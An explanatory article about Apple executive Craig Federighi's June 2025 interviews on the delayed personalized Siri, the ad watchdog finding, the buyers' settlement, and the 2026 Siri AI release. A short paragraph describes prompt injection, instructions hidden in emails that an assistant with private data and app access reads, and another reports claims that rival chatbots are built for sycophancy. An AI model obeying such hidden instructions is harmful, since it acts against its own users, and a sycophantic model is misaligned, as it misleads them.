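# Craig Federighi's June 2025 interviews on Apple's pace in AI

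## What Apple promised in 2024 and who interviewed Federighi in June 2025

Craig Federighi, Apple's senior vice president of software engineering, runs the teams that build the operating systems for the iPhone, iPad and Mac. Greg Joswiak heads its marketing. In June 2025, during the week of Apple's Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC), where it previews each year's software, the two gave a series of interviews largely about artificial intelligence. At WWDC a year earlier, Apple had shown a far more capable version of Siri, the voice assistant built into iPhones since 2011. It advertised the new Siri alongside a new iPhone, then postponed the features in March 2025. Interviewers asked what had gone wrong and whether Apple had fallen behind Google and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Apple released a rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, in September 2026.

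### The Siri that Apple showed in June 2024

At its keynote on 10 June 2024, Apple introduced Apple Intelligence, its name for the generative AI features in its operating systems. Most were tools inside existing apps, for jobs like rewriting a paragraph, summarizing notifications or cleaning up a photo. In a separate segment on Siri, Apple announced two sets of changes. The first, which it shipped, gave Siri a new look on screen, let people type to it, and made it more tolerant of speakers who stumble over words. The second, which reporters took to calling the personalized Siri, would let Siri draw on the user's own data, understand what was on the screen, and carry out actions inside apps.

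Federighi gave an example a year later, in the joint interview that Ulanoff (2025) wrote up for the website TechRadar in *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence*. A user asks Siri for the podcast that "Joz" (Joswiak) sent. The user doesn't specify an app, date or title, and Joswiak might have sent the link by text or email, so Siri first has to find it. To make this possible, Apple had built a semantic index, an on-device catalog of the user's messages, mail, photos and files that software can search by meaning as well as by matching words. A search for a podcast could then find a message reading "you have to hear this episode".

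After finding the episode, Siri might play it, which requires the podcast app. Apps use an interface called App Intents to declare to the system which actions they can perform, such as playing a given episode. Siri selects the action and specifies the episode it found, and the app plays it. "That piece is the piece that we have not delivered, yet," Federighi told Ulanoff.

Apple's June 2024 press release had almost the same example, with a podcast recommended by "Jamie". Lawyers for iPhone buyers quote it in their *Second Consolidated Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), alongside a harder request, "When is Mom's flight landing?" To answer that, Siri would have to find the flight in the user's messages or mail and then check it against live tracking. Apple described both examples in the future tense, writing that Siri "will be able to" do these things.

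### The advertising and the delay

Apple began selling the iPhone 16 in September 2024 as "the first iPhone built for Apple Intelligence", although none of the Apple Intelligence software was ready on launch day. The features came in batches on 28 October, 11 December and 31 March, according to the National Advertising Division's *Final Decision* (2025). The division, the US advertising industry's own watchdog, had opened an inquiry into Apple's claims without waiting for a complaint. It found that Apple had described the three missing Siri abilities on a web page headed "Available Now" as if they already existed, in phrases such as "Apple Intelligence empowers Siri with onscreen awareness".

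Apple also made a commercial, "More Personal Siri", in which Siri tells a character played by Bella Ramsey the name of someone the character met months earlier at a particular place. How widely Apple showed it is in dispute. Joswiak remembered "one round" of the advertisement, in October. The buyers allege that it ran from September, during baseball playoffs and NFL games, on YouTube and social media and in movie theaters, and that it reached hundreds of millions of people. That last figure is their own estimate, and they had good reason to make it large because they were suing Apple. But Tsai (2026), in *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*, quotes the news site MacRumors, which also reported that the Siri advertising ran for several months. That is hard to reconcile with a single round in October.

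On 7 March 2025, Apple announced that the personalized Siri would be late, and it took the Ramsey commercial off YouTube at about the same time.

The watchdog closed its case on 10 April and published the result on 22 April. It found that a reasonable reader of the web page would have wrongly thought the new Siri came with the iPhone 16. Apple had pointed to a footnote saying features would arrive "in the coming months", but the watchdog judged it too small and too far from the claims. By then Apple had put a bold notice under each Siri feature saying that it was still in development, and the watchdog accepted the corrected page. It did not judge the commercial, because Apple promised to stop running it permanently. The buyers' lawyers later wrote that the watchdog had found the iPhone 16 marketing "false and misleading". The decision was milder, saying that Apple's claims of availability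 lacked support when Apple first made them. Apple said it disagreed with the findings about features that had since shipped, but would follow the recommendations.

### The lawsuit

Peter Landsheft, an iPhone buyer, sued Apple in federal court in California on 19 March 2025, and the court combined seven similar suits with his. The buyers argued that they had overpaid for phones because Apple had advertised features that did not exist. Apple asked the court to dismiss the case that September. It argued that its marketing had misled nobody because it had delivered nearly two dozen Apple Intelligence features and had said from the start that they would arrive over time. The buyers' lawyers summarize this defense in *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval* (2026). Federighi and Joswiak had made much the same argument to interviewers in June.

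The two sides reached an outline deal in December 2025 and signed the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) on 5 May 2026. Apple pays $250 million and admits no wrongdoing, so no court has decided whether the advertising deceived anyone. Apple said it had settled claims about "the availability of two additional features". The watchdog had listed three, but Federighi had also told Ulanoff about only two, the wider range of actions and the use of personal knowledge.

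As of December 2026, the deal has only preliminary approval, which a judge gave in July. The final hearing is on 24 February 2027, and nobody will receive money before then. Lake (2026) reports in *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* that owners have until 21 December 2026 to file. The standard payment is $25 a phone, but it could rise to as much as $95 if few people claim. In November the buyers' lawyers expected claimants to get at least $61.06, the amount their own experts think each buyer overpaid.

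Only people who file can receive what sounds like full compensation. The settlement covers about 37 million phones, and paying $61.06 on each would take roughly $2.26 billion, nine times the fund. After lawyers' fees, which may reach $70 million, and other costs, the fund could pay that amount on about 2.8 million phones, or one in thirteen.

The deal does not cover two related matters. In a shareholder suit over the same delay, the National Pension Service's *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) names Federighi as a defendant, along with Apple's then chief executive, Tim Cook. The Asia Business Daily reported that South Korea's Fair Trade Commission decided in May 2026 to speed up its own investigation of the advertising.

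### The June 2025 keynote and the interviews

Apple opened WWDC 2025 on 9 June with a 90-minute keynote, and Federighi dealt with Siri near the start, in a few words. The work "needed more time to reach our high-quality bar", he said, and there would be more to share "in the coming year". Apple later confirmed that this meant 2026. "The silence surrounding Siri was deafening," the Forrester analyst Dipanjan Chatterjee told the Associated Press, whose report Liedtke (2025), in *Apple admits it's not ready to roll out Siri AI*, wrote. The interviews were where Apple said more. Three of them dealt with the Siri delay:

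- Justine Ezarik, the YouTuber known as iJustine, spoke to Federighi at the conference. AppleInsider (2025) dates his remarks to Monday 9 June. He told her that the new Siri features worked inside Apple but not well enough to ship.
- Joanna Stern, the Wall Street Journal's personal technology columnist, sat down with Federighi and Joswiak the day after the keynote. The Journal put out a seven-minute cut on 10 June and the full 24 minutes on 13 June.
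- Mark Spoonauer, global editor in chief of Tom's Guide, and Lance Ulanoff, editor at large of TechRadar, interviewed both executives for a podcast shortly after the keynote. Federighi gave them his fullest technical account of the delay, which he put down to a first design that never became reliable enough.

John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, records a live episode of his podcast *The Talk Show* during WWDC week. Apple executives had appeared on it every year since 2015, but they declined in 2025. Gruber did not speculate about why. AppleInsider suggested that Apple might be moving toward "more controlled messaging" or that Gruber had offended the company. Stern's questions were no gentler than those Apple could have expected from Gruber.

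### Four minutes out of a hundred

Stern began by asking where the smarter Siri was. In the full interview, *Apple Execs on What Went Wrong With Siri, iOS 26 and More* (Stern, 2025), Federighi replied in part that the 2024 show ran 100 minutes, with about 40 on Apple Intelligence and about eight of those on Siri. He said Apple had since shipped what it showed in four of those eight minutes.

"You marketed it though," Stern objected. "You showed this. How did that happen?" Joswiak replied that Apple had expected to deliver by the end of 2024. Federighi again pointed to the event's running time. He complained that the coverage made the whole event seem to be about Siri, when the undelivered parts took up 4% of it: "The 96 other percent of that event was about other things." He granted that the Ramsey commercial was specifically about Siri, but said that Apple had by and large been marketing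 Apple Intelligence.

By his round numbers, four minutes is indeed 4% of the whole event, but it is also 10% of the 40 minutes on Apple Intelligence and half of the eight minutes on Siri.

The 4% figure is a fair answer to anyone who remembers WWDC 2024 as a Siri launch. But it is nearly useless as a measure of how well Apple kept its AI promises, because an hour of the event had nothing to do with Apple Intelligence. Even if Apple had shipped no AI features, Federighi could have used the same method to say that 60% of the event was about other things.

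Ten percent is the better figure for Apple's defense, and it is odd that he did not use it. It fits Joswiak's remark that "we delivered almost everything that we promised", which he backed with a count of more than 20 features. By minutes or by features, Apple did ship most of what it had called Apple Intelligence, if later than iPhone 16 buyers might have supposed. The weakness is that every minute counts the same, so that a tool for making new emoji weighs as much as an assistant that can find things in your mail and act on them. Buyers do not seem to have seen it that way. In a Morgan Stanley survey from November 2024, which the buyers cite in their complaint, an upgraded Siri was the Apple Intelligence feature that interested prospective iPhone buyers most. (Apple's commercials had been running for weeks by then, so some of that interest may have been Apple's own work.)

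But Stern had asked about Siri, and Apple had shipped 50% of the Siri features it promised. Even that figure probably overstates Apple's progress. The half that shipped mostly improved conversation with Siri, through typing, a new look, and better handling of slips of the tongue, and added some knowledge of Apple's products. The missing half would have let Siri find and play the podcast.

Stern's follow-up was about Apple's marketing, which none of these shares measures. Federighi was counting minutes of a developer keynote, while the buyers were complaining about web pages and commercials. The Ramsey commercial was entirely about the undelivered Siri. Federighi's broader claim that Apple had mostly been selling Apple Intelligence and not Siri also fits poorly with what the National Advertising Division had found two months earlier. The watchdog wrote that much of Apple's advertising promoted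 the new features, "highlighting, in particular, the anticipated updates to Siri's functionality".

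## Why the new Siri was late and what Federighi would promise about its date

Federighi said the missing Siri features were late because Apple had planned two versions, which he called V1 and V2, and found V1 too unreliable to release. V1 was the Siri shown in the 2024 keynote. Apple was working on V2 at the same time, and it was the design the company ultimately wanted. He described it to Ulanoff as "a deeper end-to-end architecture".

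By Federighi's account, V1 was working shortly before WWDC 2024, and Apple had "high confidence" that it could deliver it by December or, failing that, by spring. After the conference, engineers spent months getting V1 to work with more App Intents and improving its search, which made it better but not good enough. He told Stern that V1 could do the "basic capabilities" Apple had shown, but fell short once users "got off the beaten path".

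Users can easily leave that path with an assistant like this, because they can ask Siri for anything, in any words, and the answer may lie in personal data that no Apple engineer has seen. Someone rehearsing a demonstration knows that Joswiak sent one podcast, in a text message. A stranger's phone might have two contacts called Joz, several podcasts, and a message that reads only "this one!"

Small errors also add up. To play the podcast, Siri has to understand the request, find the right message and choose the right action. If each step works 93% of the time, all three work only about 80% of the time.

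Apple's own figure was similar. In March 2025 the Bloomberg reporter Mark Gurman described an internal meeting at which Robby Walker, then in charge of Siri, explained the delay to the team. *Apple’s Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes* (Willison, 2025) quotes a passage from Gurman's report in which Walker said the technology worked properly only "two-thirds to 80% of the time". Even at 80%, a person making five such requests a day would see at least one failure on two days out of three.

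Joswiak told Stern that V1 had "an error rate that we felt was unacceptable", but gave no number. Walker's range makes Joswiak's claim easy to believe. Walker gave that range to colleagues three months before the interviews, so Apple did not invent the reliability explanation for the press.

Security may also have contributed to the delay, as the programmer Simon Willison suspected when Apple announced it. *Apple Is Delaying the 'More Personalized Siri' Apple Intelligence Features* (Willison, 2025) pointed to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions for an AI system in text that it will read. The new Siri would read emails from strangers, have access to private data and be able to act in apps, which Willison called "the worst possible combination". Federighi did not mention this risk in June, and Walker's reported remarks were about quality, so Willison's explanation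 remains a hunch.

In spring 2025 Apple gave up on V1 and moved to V2. Federighi said Apple told the public as soon as it realized it had to switch.

### Was the 2024 demonstration demoware?

Critics doubted that V1 had ever worked. John Gruber made the fullest case a few days after Apple announced the delay. *Something Is Rotten in the State of Cupertino* (Gruber, 2025) ranks announced features by how much access a company will give outsiders. At level 1, the company's own staff demonstrate the feature to reporters. At level 2, reporters try it under supervision. At level 3, the company releases a beta (a test version), and at level 4, the feature ships.

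Every Apple Intelligence feature that had shipped by March 2025 was already at level 1 in June 2024. Gruber had watched an Apple employee use Writing Tools to make an email "more friendly", and asked whether the result was the same every time. The employee laughed and said no. When the employee ran it again, a few words changed, which Gruber took as proof that the demonstration was live.

Nobody outside Apple saw anything like that for the personalized Siri. Apple did not demonstrate it to reporters at WWDC, at the iPhone 16 launch three months later, or when it announced the delay. Gruber rated it level 0, vaporware, and concluded that Apple had shown "a concept video" rather than a demo.

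In June, Federighi and Joswiak denied that the Siri demo had been fake. "We were filming real working software with a real large language model," Federighi told Stern, adding that the semantic search was real too. Joswiak rejected the "narrative" that it was "demoware only", saying Apple had expected to ship it later that year.

In Daring Fireball's *Apple’s Spin on the Personalized Siri Apple Intelligence Reset* (2025), Gruber accepted for the sake of argument that Apple had "working code" in June 2024, though he could not verify it. He was also "quite certain" that Apple's executives had believed they could ship it. But he rewatched the keynote video and found no single shot that showed a request leading to a result. The video kept cutting from the iPhone to the presenter, Kelsey Peterson, which made the demonstration "almost like a series of screenshots". He wrote that one reason for the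 cuts was that the software took so long to respond. According to Gruber, Apple's own rule is that a presenter must also be able to do any recorded demonstration in one take.

Part of the trouble is that "working" can mean very different things:

- Real code produces each result, perhaps slowly and in separate shots. Federighi claimed this much for June 2024.
- Someone can carry out the whole request in one take, with visitors watching. Apple never let reporters see V1 do this.
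- The software copes with strangers' requests on their own phones. Apple agrees that V1 did not do this well enough.

Outsiders could check only the one-take standard, by studying the video and noting what Apple offered to show them. They had to rely on people inside the company for the claim that real code existed. Gruber's sources in Apple's software group had never seen a build with the feature before the keynote, though they thought their jobs would have given them access to one. This is some evidence that no such build existed, but as Gruber acknowledged, a small team could have kept it to itself.

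Federighi's answer addresses the accusation that Apple made the whole thing up, but it is much weaker against the charge of demoware, software that works only well enough to be shown. By his own description, V1 handled what Apple showed and failed when people asked for other things, which nearly fits that definition. Joswiak's reply was about what Apple intended, and a sincere plan to finish the software doesn't show what it could do in June 2024. The blogger Michael Tsai, whom Daring Fireball quotes, thought even "demoware" was "charitable" for something Apple could not demonstrate to reporters in a controlled setting.

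Gruber uses "vaporware" to mean a product that a company has promised but not shipped. The new Siri fitted that definition in June 2025, regardless of what Apple had running internally. A year later, Thurrott's *What If Siri … Just Worked?* went further and dismissed the 2024 announcements as "vaporware and lies". Calling them lies goes beyond the evidence, since even Gruber thought that the executives had believed in their schedule.

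### "Half of V2" or "tore it to the ground"

In the June interviews, Federighi did not explain how V1 and V2 differed, as heise online's *Apple software boss* (2025) pointed out. He was clearer at a meeting with Apple's staff that August. "We initially wanted to do a hybrid architecture," he said, according to AppleInsider, but that approach "wasn't going to get us to Apple quality". The hybrid merged Siri's existing system with new language models, according to iClarified. AppleInsider attributed the difficulty to combining a language model with everyday tasks such as setting alarms. Apple was now using one new architecture for everything.

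This helps explain an odd remark Federighi made in June. Ulanoff asked whether V2 meant completely rebuilding Siri, and Federighi said it did not. V1 was "sort of half of the V2 architecture", he said, and Apple was extending it "across the entire Siri experience". If V1 was new software attached to the old Siri, Apple could keep the new software and replace the rest.

A year later, Apple gave a different account. Mike Rockwell, who had taken over Siri in 2025, spoke to reporters after the June 2026 keynote. 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* quotes him as saying that the first version Apple built the year before was "sort of incremental on top of the original Siri" and that "we had it working". Apple also had a design that called for much bigger changes, and chose that one. Rockwell said Apple "tore it to the ground" and "rebuilt it from the ground up".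 Apple's June 2026 announcement also described Siri as rebuilt from the ground up.

Despite the apparent contradiction, this account fits fairly well with Federighi's if Rockwell's first version was V1. The version "incremental on top of the original Siri" sounds like the hybrid, and Apple's existing, more ambitious design sounds like V2. TechRadar's *‘We tore it to the ground’* (2026) dated the incremental version to 2025, and Apple was still working on V1 until that spring. Rockwell would then be describing what happened to the old Siri, while Federighi was describing what happened to the new code.

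The simpler and more likely reading is that Rockwell and Federighi both meant V1. Federighi told staff in August 2025 that the "end-to-end revamp" had already "given us the results we needed", and an end-to-end revamp is not incremental. But Rockwell could have been describing a version from later in 2025, perhaps even the V2 that Federighi said was running in June. Siri AI was built on newer models, some of them from a deal with Google, and a second change of plan would help explain why it came later than the press expected. In that case, we could learn little about the Siri that Apple released from V1 being "half" of V2.

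Their reasons for dropping it are harder to reconcile. Federighi, Joswiak and Walker all said that the software made too many mistakes. Rockwell said that it worked but was not "really delivering on the vision". Both may be true, and Apple's ambitions did grow. In August Federighi promised staff "a much bigger upgrade than we envisioned". But Rockwell was introducing a new product, so he had reason to present starting again as a bold decision rather than a response to the failure rate of 20% or more that Walker gave. That failure rate better explains why Apple missed its first deadline.

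### What Federighi would say about the date

When Stern asked when the new Siri would arrive, Federighi replied that Apple wanted the software "very much in hand" before it discussed dates. He explained to Ulanoff and Spoonauer what "in hand" meant: "We will announce the date when we're ready to seed it," in Spoonauer's version (*Apple WWDC Interview*, 2025). Seeding software means giving a test version to developers and other outsiders. Siri would therefore reach level 3 on Gruber's scale before Apple named a date, whereas in 2024 Apple had announced a schedule when Siri was at level 0.

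He also refused to preview Apple's plans. When Stern asked whether the update would bring only the features from 2024 or something more, such as a conversational companion, Federighi said he would love to talk about it but that doing so might "misset expectations".

He was more open about what already existed. He told Ulanoff that V2 was "working in-house" but not yet at the quality level that would make it "a great Apple feature". He joked that he could demonstrate it, but he did not. So outsiders in June 2025 were no better able to check V2 than they had been to check V1 a year earlier, though Apple was no longer using the feature to sell phones.

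Apple did commit to a year. The March 2025 statement, which TidBITS's *Apple Delays “More Personalized” Siri* (2025) reproduces, promised the features "in the coming year", and Federighi repeated the phrase in the June keynote. The phrase was a poor choice because many people would take it to mean within twelve months, which would be by March 2026 counting from the statement or June 2026 counting from the keynote. Apple told reporters that it meant 2026. According to iClarified, Federighi confirmed the year when asked but still declined to "pre-communicate a date". Daring Fireball noted that Apple could therefore ship in December 2026 and still say it had kept its word.

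### The release in September 2026

The press expected a more precise date than Apple had given. Gurman reported during WWDC 2025 that Apple was aiming for spring 2026, and in August AppleInsider still expected a spring release. Spring passed without one, and on 8 June 2026 Apple presented Siri AI in what Michigan Public (2026) described as "a string of videotaped demonstrations". Apple again used recordings, but this time it left in the waiting time. Stratechery's *The iPhone’s Last Stand* noted that Apple had taken "great pains to show actual demos — spinning indicators and all".

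Outsiders could test the new Siri AI almost immediately. In *I tested the new Siri AI against Apple's claims*, published nine days after the keynote, Jones (2026) described repeating demonstrations from the keynote with questions about Jones's own personal data. No reporter had been able to do that with V1.

Apple was even more careful about dates than Federighi had said it would be. He had promised a date once Siri was ready to seed, but Apple seeded it without announcing one. During the summer, the blog post *The New Siri AI* noted that Apple had yet to confirm whether Siri AI would come with iOS 27 in September or later in the year. Mendes (2026) reported in *Apple confirms iOS 27 release date* that Apple announced the date on 9 September, and Apple's release notice (2026) followed on 14 September.

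The new Siri arrived about 21 months after Apple's original target of December 2024. Many people had taken "the coming year" to mean within twelve months. By that reading, it was six months late counting from the March statement and three months late counting from the keynote. Apple met its 2026 commitment with more than three months to spare.

Siri AI was unavailable in the European Union at launch, the technology site Gagadget reported in editions linked from Kratiuk's *Важливе про iOS 27*, a Ukrainian guide to the update. On release day, Apple had not yet met its commitment to customers there. A smaller limit was that only some devices let users adjust how expressive the voice is. The only iPhones that Popular Science's *Every cool thing you can do with Apple’s new Siri AI app* lists for this feature are the 17 Pro, the 17 Pro Max and the Air, which leaves out the iPhone 16 that Apple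 had advertised with the new Siri.

### Whether the wait made Siri reliable

Beta testers found Siri much better but still flawed. Techlicious called it "a clear step up" from the old one, though "a couple of the headline tricks still fall flat". RedShark News pointed to user forums full of complaints about slow results, vanished queries and misunderstood requests. Because the software was unfinished, these complaints count for less than tests of the release.

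The largest of those came from the technology writer David Pogue, who put 125 requests to the finished version. Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, reported that Pogue was impressed. In Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026), Jason Snell saw "some surprising successes and a few failures" in the results and thought that Apple most needed to connect Siri to more apps, including Health.

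"A few" failures allows only a rough comparison with the 2025 version. Walker said that version worked between two-thirds and 80% of the time, which would mean 25 to 42 failures in 125 requests. Even with a dozen failures, Siri AI would have got about 90% right. The comparison somewhat favors Siri AI, because Walker was talking about the hard, personalized features, while Pogue also asked for easier things.

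Pogue's follow-up, *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (2026), logged about a day of ordinary use. By this report's count, Siri handled 12 of 14 requests properly. It could not find a photo of Pogue with Tim Cook, and when asked for the nearest food, it gave directions to a vending machine inside a locked federal building.

Twelve out of 14 is 86%, but an assistant that worked only 80% of the time would do at least that well on 14 requests nearly half the time. Pogue also chose the day to show off what Siri could do. The log is strong evidence of what Siri AI can do, but not of how reliably it does it. Siri gave the departure time of Pogue's flight, found in an old email what job a new acquaintance had once held at CNN, and sent the photo on the screen when told to "send this to Nicki." Apple had promised these abilities in 2024.

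Personal search also worked for other users. In *Siri Successes and Failures*, podfeet (2026) asked Siri whether a donation to the maker of an app called Blip had gone through. Within a second or two, Siri found a thank-you email from July 2025 and a completed reminder.

The complaints were often about much simpler requests. podfeet, who relies on Siri during long walks, found it had become "very hit or miss" on them since the update. Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, called the new Siri "really capable" but waited several seconds for it to pause audio, and remembered the old Siri as at least a little faster. The hybrid design would have left these everyday jobs to Siri's existing system. Moving them to the new architecture may have made them slower, though neither writer tested that.

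## Whether Apple was trying to build a chatbot

Federighi thought some of the disappointment over Siri was about a product Apple had never promised. He told Ulanoff that when the new features failed to appear, people reacted with "What happened, Apple? I thought you were going to give us your chatbot." He used "chatbot" to mean a program like ChatGPT, which people open to have a conversation.

Federighi was right that Apple had not promised a chatbot in 2024, because the Siri it showed that year did not need a chat window. Gurman reported in *Apple to revamp Siri as built-in iPhone, Mac chatbot* (January 2026) that Apple still planned to release the delayed features as a "non-chatbot update", with a chatbot to follow later in the year.

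### AI inside the features people already use

Federighi told Stern that Apple planned to use generative AI as "an enabling technology for features across our operating system", which people might use without noticing. He contrasted this with a chatbot, saying, "There's no destination, there's no app called Apple Intelligence."

Live Translation, which Apple announced that week, shows what he had in mind. When a text arrives in a language you don't speak, the Messages app offers to translate it. With a separate chatbot, you would have to copy the text, switch apps, paste it in and ask for a translation, then repeat the process for your reply. Call Screening, which answers unknown callers and asks what they want, is a stronger example because even a very capable chatbot can't answer your phone calls from its own app.

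The best argument for Apple's approach is that the maker of the operating system knows what the user is doing and controls the tools they need. Federighi told Spoonauer that AI should be "within reach whenever you need it", with access to those tools. People who wanted a chatbot could use ChatGPT, which Federighi called the best one and Apple had built into Siri. At the 2025 conference Apple added ChatGPT to more of its software, including its image generator and its programming tools.

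Ben Thompson supported this policy in *Apple Retreats*, an article in his newsletter Stratechery. He argued that Apple is good at finished products but bad at cloud services, which are never finished and improve through use, so it was wise to rely on "partners who are actually good at building AI". Federighi presented the division of labor as a choice about what Apple should make, but Thompson saw it as a retreat from something Apple did badly.

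The plan had less to offer people who just wanted to talk. Spoonauer asked about those who use ChatGPT or Google's Gemini for life advice, or as a therapist. Federighi called that "a reasonable thing to do" and said many people found it a powerful way to gather their thoughts and brainstorm. He said "time will tell where we go there", but that building such a chatbot was "not the main thing we've set out to do at this time". Someone who only wants to talk through a divorce or a job offer isn't partway through a task in another app, so there is no existing feature for the AI to improve. In 2025, Apple relied on ChatGPT to serve these users.

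### The internet analogy

Stern said that she mostly used competitors' AI products and asked whether Apple could keep up. Federighi replied by comparing AI to the internet. His argument went roughly like this:

- AI is a technological wave on the scale of the internet.
- The internet was so vast that many companies could build on it. Nobody complained that Apple had no Amazon, search engine or site for cat videos of its own.
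- Apple gained anyway, because the internet made its products more useful and Apple made the internet easier to use.
- Apple can likewise gain from AI without supplying every AI service, so it doesn't matter if its customers use other companies' products for some tasks.

This is a good argument for leaving some services to others, but it doesn't help decide which ones. Apple has built some internet products itself, including its web browser, Safari, and the maps that replaced Google's on the iPhone in 2012.

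An assistant that operates the phone is more like Safari than Amazon. A shop needs only a browser to reach iPhone owners, but an assistant that reads their messages and acts in their apps needs access that Apple controls, so no other company could fully build one for the iPhone. Gurman also noted that, unlike other companies' chatbots on Apple devices, the Siri that Apple was planning could look at open windows and act on what was in them.

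Readers raised the same objection within days in the comments under AppleInsider's *Apple execs explain Apple's position in the AI race*, which defended the analogy. "Nobody is seriously asking Apple to directly compete with Amazon," wrote one, who said people wanted Apple to keep its own promises. Another argued that talking to a device in ordinary language would become a core part of using it, and so was "not comparable to Amazon or YouTube".

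Federighi partly conceded the point. In the same answer, he said he hoped Siri would be "maybe ultimately indispensable" to people's daily routine. A few minutes earlier, Stern had said that people expected Siri to be as good as the competition or better. Federighi replied, "I think ultimately it should be," and called that Apple's mission. So the analogy with an online bookshop may excuse Apple for not making every kind of AI product, but by his own standard it does not excuse a weak Siri.

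### Who was asking for a chatbot?

Michael Tsai thought Apple's executives were arguing against a straw man. "I have never heard someone wish for an Apple chatbot," he wrote in *Apple’s Spin on AI and iPadOS Multitasking* (2025). He found Apple's strategy mostly sensible but faulted its execution, because some features were late and others were worse than their rivals. Tsai later added a reply from a writer who agreed about users but said "lots of people" did call Apple behind for lacking a chatbot. This writer thought investors in particular had decided that AI meant chatbots.

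Federighi was therefore answering a real complaint, though not the one that most bothered people like Tsai. But whatever Apple had intended Siri to be, users could judge it by ChatGPT without asking Apple for a chatbot. By October 2025, according to Gurman, more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week. They were getting used to asking follow-up questions and looking up old answers. In Daring Fireball's *Gurman Scoops ‘Campos’, Apple’s Codename for a Chatbot-Based Siri* (2026), John Gruber complained that even when Siri got something right, "you can never refer back to previous interactions", though he looked up old ChatGPT conversations almost every day.

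### "Not our primary goal"

Federighi's denials were less absolute than they sounded. He told Ulanoff that a chatbot "was never the goal, and it remains not our primary goal." He denied that it had been the goal in the past, but left open whether it was now a secondary one. He similarly qualified his therapist answer with "the main thing", "at this time" and "time will tell".

He was blunter with Stern, telling her that Apple's goal was "not to create another chatbot". Even then, he was criticizing "a bolted-on chatbot on the side", which does not rule out a chatbot built into the system.

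Federighi's two joint interviewers also quoted him differently. Ulanoff quoted him as saying that Apple Intelligence "wasn't about just building a chatbot". Spoonauer's *Apple's Craig Federighi on Siri AI* (Tom's Guide, 2026) gives what seems to be the same sentence as "this wasn't about us building a chatbot". Only Ulanoff's version, with "just", allows for a chatbot as part of a larger plan.

Much of the coverage dropped the hedges. Spoonauer's 2025 article included "time will tell" but headed the next section "Why it's not building a chatbot". Gurman reported in January 2026 that a chatbot "was never the company's goal", omitting the softer half of the sentence. *Apple plans to make Siri an AI chatbot, report says* (Silberling, 2026) made the stronger claim that Federighi had said he "didn't want Siri to be a chatbot".

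Federighi was probably honest about Apple's plans in June 2025. His hedges do not show that he expected a chatbot, since "time will tell" would have fitted any outcome. In January 2026, Gurman reported that Apple was testing a stand-alone Siri app internally and did not intend to offer it to customers. If that was right, Apple decided to release such an app less than five months before it announced one.

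### The Siri app and Federighi's explanation

The Siri AI that Apple announced in June 2026 has its own app. The app saves and syncs conversations, so a user can start one on a Mac and continue it on an iPhone. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Apple debuts Siri AI at WWDC* that the app put Siri in more direct competition with ChatGPT and Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.

At a press session after the keynote, reporters asked Federighi about his earlier position. He said that Apple still did not see Siri as "a separate chatbot, an unintegrated place you go and chitchat", but as a conversational tool for use in the middle of other things. He also said that people would want to return to a chat to continue it or look something up. Apple "did go back and forth" on how to let them, he said, and chose an app because that is where iPhone users naturally look. According to MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Explains Why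 Apple Pivoted to a Siri Chatbot App*, he added that the app "just re-embodies" what Siri already does across the system.

Siri chief Mike Rockwell gave a demonstration at the same session. He asked what everyone was bringing to a potluck lunch, and Siri collected the answers from separate text messages. He then asked which drinks would go with the food, and Siri looked it up. When he swiped down to see more, the exchange opened in the Siri app. The first request is the kind Apple had promised in 2024, while the second is a question anyone could ask ChatGPT.

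Federighi's reason for the app is good and answers Gruber's complaint exactly, but it explains only part of what the app does. According to Apple's *WWDC26* (2026) announcement, people can use the app to "revisit a past conversation or kick off a new one". Opening an app to start a new conversation is "going off to some chat experience", which Federighi said in 2025 that Apple's users would not need to do. Apple (2026) also suggested that users "brainstorm with Siri" about what to take to a potluck, although Federighi had listed brainstorming among the chatbot uses that were not Apple's main aim.

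### Rivals "racing forward" and the AI girlfriend

In 2026, Federighi talked more about what rival companies wanted from their users. He said in the keynote that some companies "appear to be racing forward, seemingly pursuing AI for the sake of AI", with too little regard for the people it was meant to serve. He named no companies, but MacRumors, in *Craig Federighi Swipes at AI Rivals Who Are 'Racing Forward'* (2026), took him to mean OpenAI, Google and Meta, and found the remark somewhat ironic after Apple's own two-year struggle with Siri. The remark is odder still if he meant Google, since Apple was using Google's models.

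He was more specific on the podcast *Mostly Human*, whose host, Laurie Segall, interviewed him and Joswiak that week. 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi and Greg Joswiak talk Siri AI and more* quotes him as saying that existing chatbots were built for "engagement" and sycophancy. He said they draw people in and encourage them to reveal things about themselves, then use that to form a connection. According to MacRumors' *Apple's Craig Federighi* (2026), he said Siri would not act as a romantic partner for anyone who wanted one: "Siri's 100 percent not into that."

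Some evidence suggests that Apple built Siri this way. Android Authority's *Siri AI won't be your AI girlfriend* (2026) reported that Siri could abruptly end conversations that crossed its limits, and that some beta users had been locked out of a thread after inappropriate requests. Six Colors' *Siri won’t be your AI girlfriend* (2026) found that Siri still lapsed into chatbot-speak at times but was quick to admit mistakes and ask for more information.

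Refusing to offer romance doesn't settle the question Spoonauer asked in 2025, because people can want help thinking through a decision without wanting a romantic partner, and they can ask for that help in the Siri app.

### Reversal or continuity

Gruber welcomed a "180° turn on chatbots" in January 2026, when his only source was Gurman's report. Gurman called it a "strategic shift". Both were using "chatbot" in its ordinary sense, to mean a program that lets people hold an open-ended conversation and resume it later. By that definition, Siri AI is a chatbot, unlike the Siri of 2025.

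Federighi was consistent only if "chatbot" means something cut off from the rest of the system or designed to keep people talking. He had already complained about "bolted-on" chatbots in 2025, so he didn't invent this meaning in 2026. Francisco Jeronimo, an analyst at the research firm IDC, saw the same aim in the new Siri, saying in WNYC's *Hey, Siri* that Apple seemed to want AI to "disappear into the operating system".

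The narrower meaning excludes too many products. Google and Samsung had also built conversational AI deep into their phones, as Gurman pointed out, so Gemini on an Android phone would not count as a chatbot either. The narrower meaning also doesn't match everything Federighi said in 2025. He told Stern that Apple Intelligence differed from a chatbot because it had no destination and no app, but Siri now has both.

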